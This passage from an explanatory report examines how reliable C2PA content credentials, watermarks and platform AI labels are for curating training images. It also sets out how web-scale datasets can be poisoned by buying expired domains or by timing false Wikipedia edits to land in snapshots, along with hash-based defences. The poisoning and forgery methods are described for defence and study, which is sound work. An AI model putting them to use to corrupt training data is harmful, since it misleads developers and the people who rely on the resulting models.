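So the validators had to catch the forgery, but by default they didn't. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that C2PA's software already contained code for checking revocation, but the available tools ran it only if the user asked. When Horshack forced the check, the signed images failed, as they should have. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to run the check by default, and thought Nikon had done everything it could.

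The problem continued after the news coverage ended. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) show that two validators gave conflicting results for an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed. Adobe's Inspect tool displayed the signature as valid, and Verifieddit displayed it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, although both tools officially conform to the standard. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon had announced it in September, and Horshack's forced check was already failing by then.

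C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Under the standard, a validator asks the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked, through a system called OCSP, so the issuer could learn that somebody is looking at a picture from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that no provenance system can reach its security goals without this check, and that there is a more private way to do it. An issuer can publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, and a validator can download the whole list without revealing which certificate it is checking, but the standard forbids such lists.

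C2PA recommends that the signing device look up its certificate's status when it signs and store the result in the manifest, so that readers don't have to look it up themselves. This would not have exposed the pug image. Nikon had probably not yet revoked the certificate when Horshack's camera signed the picture, so the manifest would have listed the certificate as good. The standard allows someone to add a newer status later, but a forger would not add one.

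For anyone collecting training images, this means a validation result shows only whether a picture passed on the day it was checked. A developer who validated Z6III pictures on 1 September 2025 and never rechecked them would still have them marked as good.

### Five security goals

Golaszewski and colleagues went well beyond the Nikon case. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They examined the standard, several validators and the programme through which C2PA certifies products. According to them, the standard makes only two security promises:

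- **Claim integrity:** validators can detect tampering with the credentials.
- **Weak file integrity:** validators can detect changes to the file, except in parts that the signer has excluded.

They argue that any trustworthy provenance system needs three more:

- **Timestamp agreement:** the camera and the validator agree on the time of signing.
- **Validator consistency:** validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
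- **Strong file integrity:** validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five security goals. They argue that making the revocation check optional is enough to defeat all five, because someone with a compromised key can alter a picture and sign it again. But a security goal fails if a single attack succeeds, so this conclusion does not measure how many signed pictures are false.

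#### Timestamps

Golaszewski and colleagues also analysed the protocols with formal methods, which model a protocol mathematically and look for ways an attacker could interfere with it. They found that the camera and the validator can have different timestamps for the same signature. The signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The researchers did this to a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

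An honest timestamping service issues only the current time, so a forger who relies on one can make a picture look newer but not older. The new timestamp correctly shows that the file existed at that moment, but it misleads readers who take it for the date of the photograph. For example, a picture of last spring's flood could pass for one taken this week. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting timestamped assertions inside the signed data, where a forger could not swap them.

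#### Excluded bytes

According to C2PA, the hard binding ensures that any change to a picture invalidates its manifest. But the standard lets a signer leave some bytes of the file out of the hash. One reason is privacy, since a photographer may want to delete the location from a picture before publishing it.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts the GPS location in this excluded range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from such a phone, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, accepted the file and displayed the false location. They suggest handling deletions with additional signatures instead of excluded ranges.

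This matters more for some training sets than others. A developer training a model to recognise places from photographs would label each picture with its GPS location, which the signature in these files does not protect, even though it protects the picture itself.

#### Contradictory validators

Disagreements like the one over Horshack's image have occurred elsewhere. The researchers found that users can get conflicting answers about whether a signature is valid, and even whether a picture is AI-generated. They blame loose rules, weak certification and missing information, such as the version of the standard that a manifest follows.

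C2PA says its certification programme gives assurance that products check credentials correctly, and that it "guarantees interoperability". Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code. They studied version 0.1, so the programme may improve, but the conflicting verdicts came from products that had already passed.

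#### Expired credentials

After a certificate expires, validators reject a signature made with it unless a trusted timestamp shows that the signature was made before the expiry date. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

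C2PA's remedy is to add a timestamp before the certificate expires, and more later if necessary. If nobody remembers to do this, an accurate photograph fails the same checks that the image of the flying pug passed in September 2025.

#### Which faults C2PA has fixed

Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns, and they still count it as failing.

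C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. Its answers to common criticisms date from September 2025, before the study. In them, it defends its use of certificates as a well-established practice that is more than 30 years old and that web browsers also rely on. Golaszewski and colleagues call the underlying cryptography "battle tested" but object to how the standard puts it together. They think C2PA could become a useful tool, but they advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

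That advice seems sound for now, but all the faults they describe have known fixes, most of which are ordinary engineering. The fault in Nikon's camera is probably even easier to fix. The Z6III already doesn't add credentials to pictures taken in some tone modes, so Nikon could also disable them in multiple exposure mode.

### A faultless camera pointed at a screen

Even if C2PA adopted every recommendation and Nikon repaired its camera, Horshack could still display the pug on a good monitor, photograph the monitor and get a valid signature.

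Researchers anticipated this problem before C2PA existed. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) calls it the "analog hole" and describes someone playing a fake video on a screen and filming it with a camera that signs its recordings. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) demonstrates the problem by using a camera app that implements C2PA to photograph a deepfake. Allen and colleagues describe a version for text, in which a person has an AI model write an essay and then retypes it in a C2PA-compliant editor, which records a human as the author.

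The faulty Nikon signed the pug with credentials that were wrong about where the image data came from. If a repaired Z6III photographs the pug on a monitor, the credentials correctly record that a Z6III took the picture at that time and that nobody altered it afterwards. The photograph misleads only people who think the pug itself was in front of the lens, much as the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle misled people who took a pocket of warm air for the weather in Paris.

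Camera makers can make the trick harder. According to the 2019 paper, flaws left by the screen are unlikely to give such a recording away, but a signed location might. For example, the coordinates of a supposed battlefield photograph might point to an apartment block. A camera that measured the distance to each part of the scene could also detect that it was photographing a flat surface.

None of this works against a staged scene. If a film crew fills a real street with actors and smoke, the recorded location and depth are both correct. A photographer can also mislead with a real event by cropping out the people who would explain it or adding a false caption later. Even a better camera could not catch these cases, because the evidence of what happened has to come from witnesses and other pictures.

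Making the screen trick harder is still worthwhile. The faulty Z6III signed a direct digital copy of the AI image, and a program could have prepared such copies in bulk. Photographing a monitor takes time and loses quality. At ten seconds each, 100,000 pictures would take about 280 hours. That would deter a prankster, but perhaps not someone with a motorised stand and a month to do the work.

### One file with two histories

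Some AI companies also put an invisible watermark in the pictures their models generate. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can read, and unlike a manifest, it survives when someone strips the file's metadata. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) show that a manifest and a watermark in the same file can contradict each other, although companies often present the two techniques as complementary.

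The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and gave each a 256-bit watermark using Pixel Seal, a method from Meta. They then signed each image twice, with a different manifest each time. The accurate manifest listed the image as "created" by the AI model and included a field for AI-generated media. The misleading one listed it as "edited" in a program called PhotoEditor and left that field out.

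All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the cryptographic checks, although each still carried a watermark that marked it as AI-generated. The researchers submitted an example to the public Content Credentials Verify site, which did not check for the watermark. The site displayed the picture as AI-generated with the honest manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one.

Nemecek and colleagues describe the difference between the two manifests as the omission of one field, but they also changed the action and the name of the software. They point out that omission alone could be enough in practice. Someone could open an AI image in Photoshop, edit it lightly and export it with accurate credentials for the edit. The standard doesn't require signers to disclose that a picture came from an AI model.

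The experiment has a weakness at the signing step. The researchers made their own certificate, and the Verify site displayed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised. To avoid the warning, a forger would need a certificate from a listed authority or a commercial program that already has one. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this would be easy, but they did not try it.

The researchers also tested a remedy that reads both signals and compares them. The detector counts a watermark as present if more than 75% of its 256 bits are right. Images without a watermark matched about half of the bits, as guessing would. For an unmarked image, reaching 75% by luck is about as likely as getting at least 192 heads in 256 coin tosses, which is less than one in a hundred trillion. Marked images matched 99.9% of the bits on average, and the worst result was 90%, even after the researchers compressed them,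 cropped them or simulated a screenshot. The combined check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory signals.

The check may not do as well elsewhere, despite its perfect score on these images. The researchers tested only one watermark, a very robust one, and controlled both the signing and the detection. Other work they cite shows that attackers can remove many invisible watermarks, which would leave only the misleading manifest. Many pictures never had a watermark. In a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

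A collector also can't tell from a contradiction alone which signal is wrong. Attackers have copied watermarks from one picture to another, so a real photograph could carry an AI model's watermark. Finding both signals in one file is a good reason to set it aside, but it doesn't prove that the image is synthetic.

The combined check could even catch some photographs of screens, if the watermark survived being photographed. Whether it would survive is still unknown, because the simulated screenshot consisted of resizing and compression, which are much gentler than photographing a screen.

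### What a collector of training images gains

A camera signature is useful evidence for a collector even though forgers can get one, because most people who generate AI images won't bother to forge a signature. Suppose a collector has 600,000 photographs and 400,000 AI images. Cameras have signed 5% of the photographs, or 30,000, and somebody has tricked a camera into signing 0.1% of the AI images, or 400. If the collector keeps only the signed pictures, the share of AI images falls from 40% to about 1.3%.

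These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two real drawbacks. The collector has thrown away 570,000 real photographs, and those that remain are not typical, because signing cameras are still unusual. For example, the system that Canon (2026) began to introduce in May 2026 is for news organisations and works with two camera models, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II. A model trained only on such pictures would have many examples of press conferences but few of family kitchens.

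The 400 forgeries matter most to a developer building a detector of AI images. The developer needs examples of real photographs, and a camera signature looks like an ideal way to label them. With that method, each forgery enters the training set as an AI image labelled "real". If all 400 came from one forger who favoured one model, the detector could learn to classify that model's images as real.

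Signatures make this kind of damage easier to undo. When Nikon revoked its certificates, a developer who had kept the manifests could have found every picture signed under them and removed it or checked it by hand. Without the manifests, there would have been no quick way to tell which pictures were affected. It is therefore worth storing the manifest with each picture, along with the date of the last check, the validator that ran it and whether it looked for revocation. The date also helps when a certificate has expired, since it shows that the signature was once valid.

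A collector can use the same records to track how reliable each signer has been, as with the archive's dates. If a newsroom's signed pictures have usually matched other reporting, its next picture deserves more trust than one from an unknown key. That trust doesn't extend to a caption somebody else adds later.

A missing manifest doesn't show that a picture is fake. Most cameras don't sign their pictures, and C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't prevent someone from removing the entire manifest. Anyone collecting pictures from the web will constantly find manifests missing, because most ways of uploading a picture remove them.

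## What online platforms do with signed images and video

Collectors usually get a signed picture from a website that has made its own copy of the file. Google and Meta help run C2PA, TikTok is a member, and LinkedIn and Pinterest have said they will use Content Credentials to label AI-generated media. Journalists and researchers have tested these companies' platforms by uploading AI-generated images and videos. The credentials in these files record that an AI model made them, so a platform that reads the credentials can label the files correctly.

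### Upload tests in 2025 and 2026

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer. In October 2025 they posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, as "Altered or synthetic content" with no mention of AI, and viewers had to click on the description to see the label.

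One test video can't show how often a platform fails. A platform that labelled 60% of AI videos would have a 40% chance of missing any one of them. Meta's and Pinterest's promises to label AI content covered only images, so missing a video did not break them.

The online publication Indicator ran a larger test at about the same time. It published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second round in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

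In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (21 September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well. When they checked 24 hours later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

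| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The different mix of tools probably doesn't fully explain Instagram's rise. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. At the March rate of one in seven, the chance of it labelling all five would be about 1 in 17,000 if the uploads were independent. They may not have been independent, since Indicator found that the result also depended on the uploading device.

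Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded what they could from each platform. Most of the original provenance signals were gone, but the invisible watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect had survived. TikTok consistently added its own credentials to the files it had labelled, and YouTube did so for some files. Another platform could read these credentials later.

This test was also small, covering one account, one day and one kind of scene. Its main limit is that the researchers uploaded the files untouched, while people who want to deceive can remove the signals first or choose a tool that adds none. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "war" and "police", and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of those (33%) had an AI label on the platform. The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted only fakes they could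 recognise.

None of these tests used a signed photograph from a camera. YouTube can display a "Captured with a camera" note when a video's credentials support it, but software that removes the manifest from a Sora video would probably remove it from a press photographer's video too.

### Why credentials disappear

A manifest is stored in the file, separately from the pixels. Platforms usually make smaller, compressed copies of each upload. The software that does this reads the pixels and writes a new file without the manifest, unless somebody has programmed it to copy the manifest too.

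Copying the old manifest into the new file doesn't work either, because compression changes the bytes and the hash no longer matches. *C2PA content credentials* (2026), a page from IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, lists one such picture among the news images IPTC collected in July. The manifest's signature was valid, but the image had changed after signing. To keep the history intact, a platform has to sign a new manifest, as editing software does.

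Screenshots lose the manifest because they record only what is on the screen. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026) advises people to avoid screenshots and always work with the original exported file. A newsroom can follow that advice, but it can't stop its readers from taking screenshots.

News sites can also lose manifests. An anonymous engineer quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* recalled that the newsroom's software for importing pictures stripped manifests until the vendor agreed to fix it. Many sites also use a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of their images and often resizes them. Cloudflare, one of the largest, can preserve credentials, but only if the site's owner turns the setting on, according to PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025).

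A platform receives the original file and could read its metadata before making a copy, so stripping doesn't fully explain the missing labels. TikTok names C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods, yet in September it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, though both had valid credentials. A platform can also fail to label a file because it checks for the wrong metadata. Meta's AI tool uses an older metadata field instead of Content Credentials, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* concludes from Indicator's March results that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not checking that field.

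### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA recommends combining the embedded manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint, and calls the result "Durable Content Credentials". Recovery with a watermark works as follows:

1. The tool that makes the picture hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in an online database.
2. A platform compresses the picture and drops the embedded manifest, but the identifier survives.
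3. A reader's software extracts the identifier and uses it to find the manifest in the database.

The fingerprint helps identify pictures whose watermark is missing or damaged. Unlike an ordinary hash, it depends on the picture's overall appearance, so it stays nearly the same after compression. Software compares it with stored fingerprints, much as a music app recognises a song from a short sample. Because the comparison relies on appearance, it can also match two different pictures that look alike.

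The most detailed assessment of these methods comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that only a valid manifest in the file, or a watermark that leads to one, justifies high confidence, and only if the manifest was created and signed in a secure environment. An ordinary camera that signs offline doesn't qualify, and the researchers want cameras to keep their keys and signing software in protected hardware. They reserve fingerprints for investigators who can compare the pictures by eye.

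A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one in one respect. Its hash belongs to the original file, so it won't match the compressed copy. The reader learns which original the copy probably came from, but has to compare the two to find out whether somebody also edited the copy. This is one reason to store a small version of the original with the manifest.

Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a few leaves in a genuine photograph of a protest. The new credentials would correctly record the use of AI, and a platform that displayed only "AI" next to the picture would discredit a real event. The researchers therefore recommend showing where the picture was edited. They expect attackers with a government's resources could defeat all three methods.

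So far, watermarks have mostly helped people recognise AI media rather than recover a photographer's credentials. In October 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google offered the public a detector, but by September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues could use tools from both. Only four of their 17 files had a watermark that those tools could read. Public detectors also let an attacker keep editing a picture and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

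### What EU and California law require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. A grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial, except individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this exception could cover a large share of social media users. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labels as one way for very large platforms to reduce the risks of deepfakes, but does not directly require platforms to use them.

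California's AI Transparency Act has applied to providers of generative AI since August 2026. They must embed a hidden disclosure with details such as the provider's name and the date of creation, offer users a visible disclosure too, and give the public a tool that detects their output. The duties that would change the results of the upload tests start in January 2027, when large platforms must check for provenance data that follow a recognised standard, keep the data where technically feasible, and let users inspect them.

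These rules require disclosure of where media came from, but they don't require the media to be accurate. For example, they require a mark on an AI-generated illustration of a correct weather forecast, but not on a ten-year-old photograph of empty supermarket shelves posted as if it were taken today.

California's rule for platforms could spread false provenance information. Some recognised standards cover unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Young and colleagues warn that platforms may display manipulated metadata alongside signed credentials.

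### How many web images have credentials

Images with credentials are still very rare on news sites, even though publishers have more reason than most to keep them. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) checks the main picture of recent articles every month. On 1 November it examined 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries, and about 40 of them (0.54%) had a C2PA manifest, up from 0.22% in July.

The low figure doesn't show how much metadata gets stripped. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that a crawler can hardly distinguish a picture that lost its metadata from one that never had any. It also reports that 89.3% of the images in September had no embedded metadata, compared with 80% in a similar 2018 survey.

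A signed image is not always a photograph. Among the July images, 15 had a manifest. OpenAI had signed six of them, more than any other signer, and IPTC itself, Adobe and Canva had signed the rest. No camera maker had signed any.

### Keeping only the signed images

A developer who wants a more truthful training corpus might consider keeping only signed images. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 captioned images, 2% of them signed, and that 1% of the signed images and 5% of the unsigned ones are misleading. An image counts as misleading if the picture and its caption together give a false impression, whether the picture is real or AI-generated. These percentages are invented, and 2% is higher than the share of signed images IPTC measured.

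| | True | Misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (kept) | 19,800 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Unsigned (discarded) | 931,000 | 49,000 | 980,000 |
| Whole corpus | 950,800 | 49,200 | 1,000,000 |

The filter lowers the share of misleading images from 4.9% to 1%. But it discards 931,000 true images (98% of them), or 19 for every misleading image it removes. It also keeps 200 misleading images, which may get less scrutiny because they have valid signatures.

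A fairer comparison is with 20,000 images picked at random, of which about 984 would be misleading. Choosing signed images therefore leaves the developer with about 784 fewer misleading ones. This helps someone who needs only a small, clean set, for example to test a model. The gain depends entirely on the assumption that signers mislead less often than other people. If 5% of the signed images were misleading too, the filter would do no better than a random choice.

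Many of the discarded images may be copies of signed ones that lost their manifests on a platform. The developer could look for them by comparing the fingerprints of the 980,000 unsigned images with those of the 20,000 signed ones, but that makes 19.6 billion pairs. Even if only one pair in a million matched by mistake, there would be 19,600 false matches, almost as many as there are signed images. Somebody would have to check the matches by eye, as Young and colleagues recommend.

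Platform labels are an unreliable substitute. A developer might collect posts that include 100,000 AI images and treat every image without an AI label as a photograph. At the 61% labeling rate from the September uploads, 39,000 of the AI images would enter the corpus as photographs. At the 33% rate for deepfakes already in circulation, 67,000 would.

It makes more sense to keep the unsigned images and use credentials where they exist. If the model should learn only from photographs, the developer can remove images labeled as AI-generated in their manifests. The developer can then spend the manual-checking budget on the remaining images.

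### How labels change what people believe

Labels could still be worthwhile if they helped people judge claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 simulated social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct AI labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

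Labels helped participants reject slightly more of the false claims illustrated by AI images, 84.9% compared with 82.1% without labels. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as a sign of truth. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing. That drop was barely statistically significant, so the evidence that labels shift errors from one kind of post to another is stronger than the evidence that they make people worse judges overall.

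The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims paired with AI images, so those posts were partly artificial, but other experiments had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that AI labels reduced belief in political posts even when the claims were true, and that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI made correct science texts less credible.

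Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Some saw only the picture, and others also saw Content Credentials, labels that describe a picture's history, at one of three levels of detail. The credentials made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source.

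But the researchers didn't have full histories for all the pictures, so they made up some missing details and used the same placeholder text for the edits. Participants couldn't tell which details were real, so some of the added trust may have come from invented ones. The experiment also didn't test whether credentials help people spot a false story.

These effects could carry over into training data when a developer pays people to mark posts as true or false. If those people see the platform's AI labels, they may reject accurate posts with AI images and accept false posts with real photographs. The developer can reduce this risk by hiding the labels until people have answered, and by storing an image's origin separately from the judgement about the post's claim.

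## Protecting web datasets with hashes

Many public image datasets contain only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites, and may get different images from the ones the curator saw.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how easily an outsider could poison web datasets, which means placing data in a training corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. Their figures describe 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have changed since, but the two weaknesses they studied show what a hash can do. In the first, a website changes after the curator has visited it, and a hash exposes the change. In the second, false text is already online when somebody copies the site, so a hash only verifies that the copy still contains the false text.

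### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset of about five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes as files. Curators publish the images' web addresses instead, partly because of cost and partly because they don't own the images, which raises copyright and privacy concerns. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) describes someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's developers replied that this was up to the website, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

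A user's software visits each address and saves whatever the website sends. The caption stays as the curator recorded it, but the image can change because websites resize pictures, replace them or close down. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and decide what the old addresses return.

None of this changes the list, so a hash of the list would still match. LAION-5B's curators published some hashes, but they computed them from the text of each image's address and caption, so the hashes could reveal an edited caption but not a different image.

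### How much an outsider could replace

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues searched ten datasets for expired domains that were for sale. They then calculated what share of the images a buyer with $1,000 could control. The image counts in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Replaceable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% (190 images) |
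| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% (2,600) |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% (204,000) |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% (747,000) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% (232,000) |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, control of 0.1% of its images was already for sale for under $1,000.

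Even these small shares can be enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture. The researchers replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model on it. The model gave the chosen picture the wrong label for six of the ten targets.

People were also still downloading the datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned only "not found" errors, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

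The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. One domain in Conceptual Captions 3M was sending different images after changing hands, but its new owner was a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. Even that would harm a dataset slightly, because the advertisement would be paired with the original image's caption.

### What the hash check costs

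The curator can protect the dataset by publishing a hash of each image file along with its address. The user's software hashes every file it downloads and discards any whose hash doesn't match the published one. An attacker who buys the domain can still send a different picture, but it won't reach the training set.

Unfortunately, a picture that the website has merely resized also fails the check. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and compared them with a new download in 2023:

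- The original dataset had 3.3 million images.
- 2.9 million were still online.
- 1.1 million still matched their original hashes.

The other 1.8 million images had changed, so a user who required matching hashes would keep only a third of the dataset. About 34,000 of its images were on expired domains in 2022, so the check would discard more than 50 changed images for each image that had been on an expired domain.

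Not all 1.8 million were good images. The researchers mention cropping, resizing and higher-resolution uploads as typical changes but give no breakdown, and some websites may have replaced the picture with one that doesn't fit the caption. The images that pass are probably not a random sample, because they come from websites that don't change their files.

Checking images with a perceptual hash, like the fingerprints that help to recover lost manifests, would keep most of the resized ones. The COYO-700M dataset came with perceptual hashes. These hashes protect against accidental changes, but an attacker who knows about them can alter a harmful image until its hash matches the original's.

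The researchers' method of searching for past attacks could also be used to protect datasets. They looked for domains whose images and registration had both changed. Among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, only three met both conditions, and two of those were false alarms. Discarding the images from three domains would remove far less data than discarding 1.8 million images. But this check would miss a hacked website, or an owner who swaps the pictures without selling the domain.

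A single hash of the whole dataset is of little use here, because two downloads will almost never be identical. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) instead computes a fingerprint for estimating how much two copies overlap. It hashes every item, then uses a method called MinHash to keep a small sample of the hashes. The sample is chosen so that the share of matching values estimates the share of items the copies have in common. For the 2018 and 2023 copies of Conceptual Captions 3M, the true overlap is 1.1 million images out of 5.1 million different files across both, or about 22%.

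Comparing these fingerprints is useful for noticing that two teams trained on quite different data, but not for finding a small attack. If someone replaced 0.01% of a dataset and nothing else changed, the 128-value fingerprints of the original and altered versions would still match about 97% of the time.

### Hashes computed too late

A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, so it helps only if the curator computed it before any attack. The original files for Conceptual Captions 3M still existed. Those for LAION-400M did not, so the researchers could compare that dataset's current images only with numerical summaries of the originals. By their measure of similarity, about 175 million of the 408 million images in LAION-400M had changed within five months of release.

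LAION-400M now has hashes, but they were probably computed from a later download of the images. If somebody had replaced an image before that download, every user who checked its hash would now accept the replacement and reject the original.

### False text in a Wikipedia snapshot

The same thing can happen to text within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, and instead publishes complete snapshots for people to download. At the time of the study, the English edition made them on the 1st and 20th of each month. Developers still use these snapshots. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, includes only the latest version of each page from Wikimedia's March 2025 snapshots.

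Suppose Wikipedia correctly says that a county's bridge opened in 1933. A vandal changes the year to 1923, and an editor restores it ten minutes later. If Wikipedia takes a snapshot between the two edits, the snapshot will always contain the wrong year. Its hash will match on every download because nobody altered the snapshot after Wikipedia made it, so the hash check that detects replaced images cannot detect this error.

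A vandal could time a false edit to end up in a snapshot, because the snapshot process worked through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often such an edit would be captured, without making any edits themselves. They used the timing of past snapshots and 18 months of edit history, which showed how quickly editors had undone earlier changes.

They estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English edition would succeed. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshots of smaller editions take less time, which makes their timing easier to predict.

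The 6.5% figure is better understood as a cautious estimate of the chance that one attempt to poison one Wikipedia article succeeds. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies write in *AI Data Security* (2025) that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", but an attacker would have to edit every article once to do that, and Wikipedia would block them long before they finished. An attacker who targets a single article can try again, so their overall chance is higher.

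### Delaying or randomising snapshots

Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which force a false edit to survive for longer.

The first defense is to copy the articles in random order. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and an article can be copied at any point during it, a false version that stays online for 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being copied.

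The second is to hold a copy before publishing it and add the corrections editors make in the meantime. According to the researchers, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove accurate text.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the error. Attackers could choose articles that few people read, or languages with few editors. An honest mistake may last even longer. If an editor wrote that the bridge opened in 1932 and cited the county archive, other editors would probably leave the date alone because it matches the source.

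Developers can get some of the same protection without waiting for Wikipedia to change. They can compare a snapshot with the next one and look for statements that have disappeared. The bridge's opening year, for example, would be 1923 in one and 1933 in the other. Many differences will be ordinary updates, such as a new population figure, so a difference only shows developers what to check. Waiting for the next snapshot also means using text that is a few weeks old.

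### What maintainers changed afterwards

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, published hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that had made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

Users still have to turn the check on, and many probably don't. The *img2dataset* documentation on PyPI recommends it to those who want to be "extra safe" but warns that some of the rejected images are still good. LAION-400M's maintainers kept the hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

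Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Other datasets did adopt hashes. CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, has a hash for every image. *DataComp* (2023) lists these hashes as a "safeguard for data poisoning". CommonPool is still a list of web addresses, so each user has to download the images from the web. Hong and colleagues report that people had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times.

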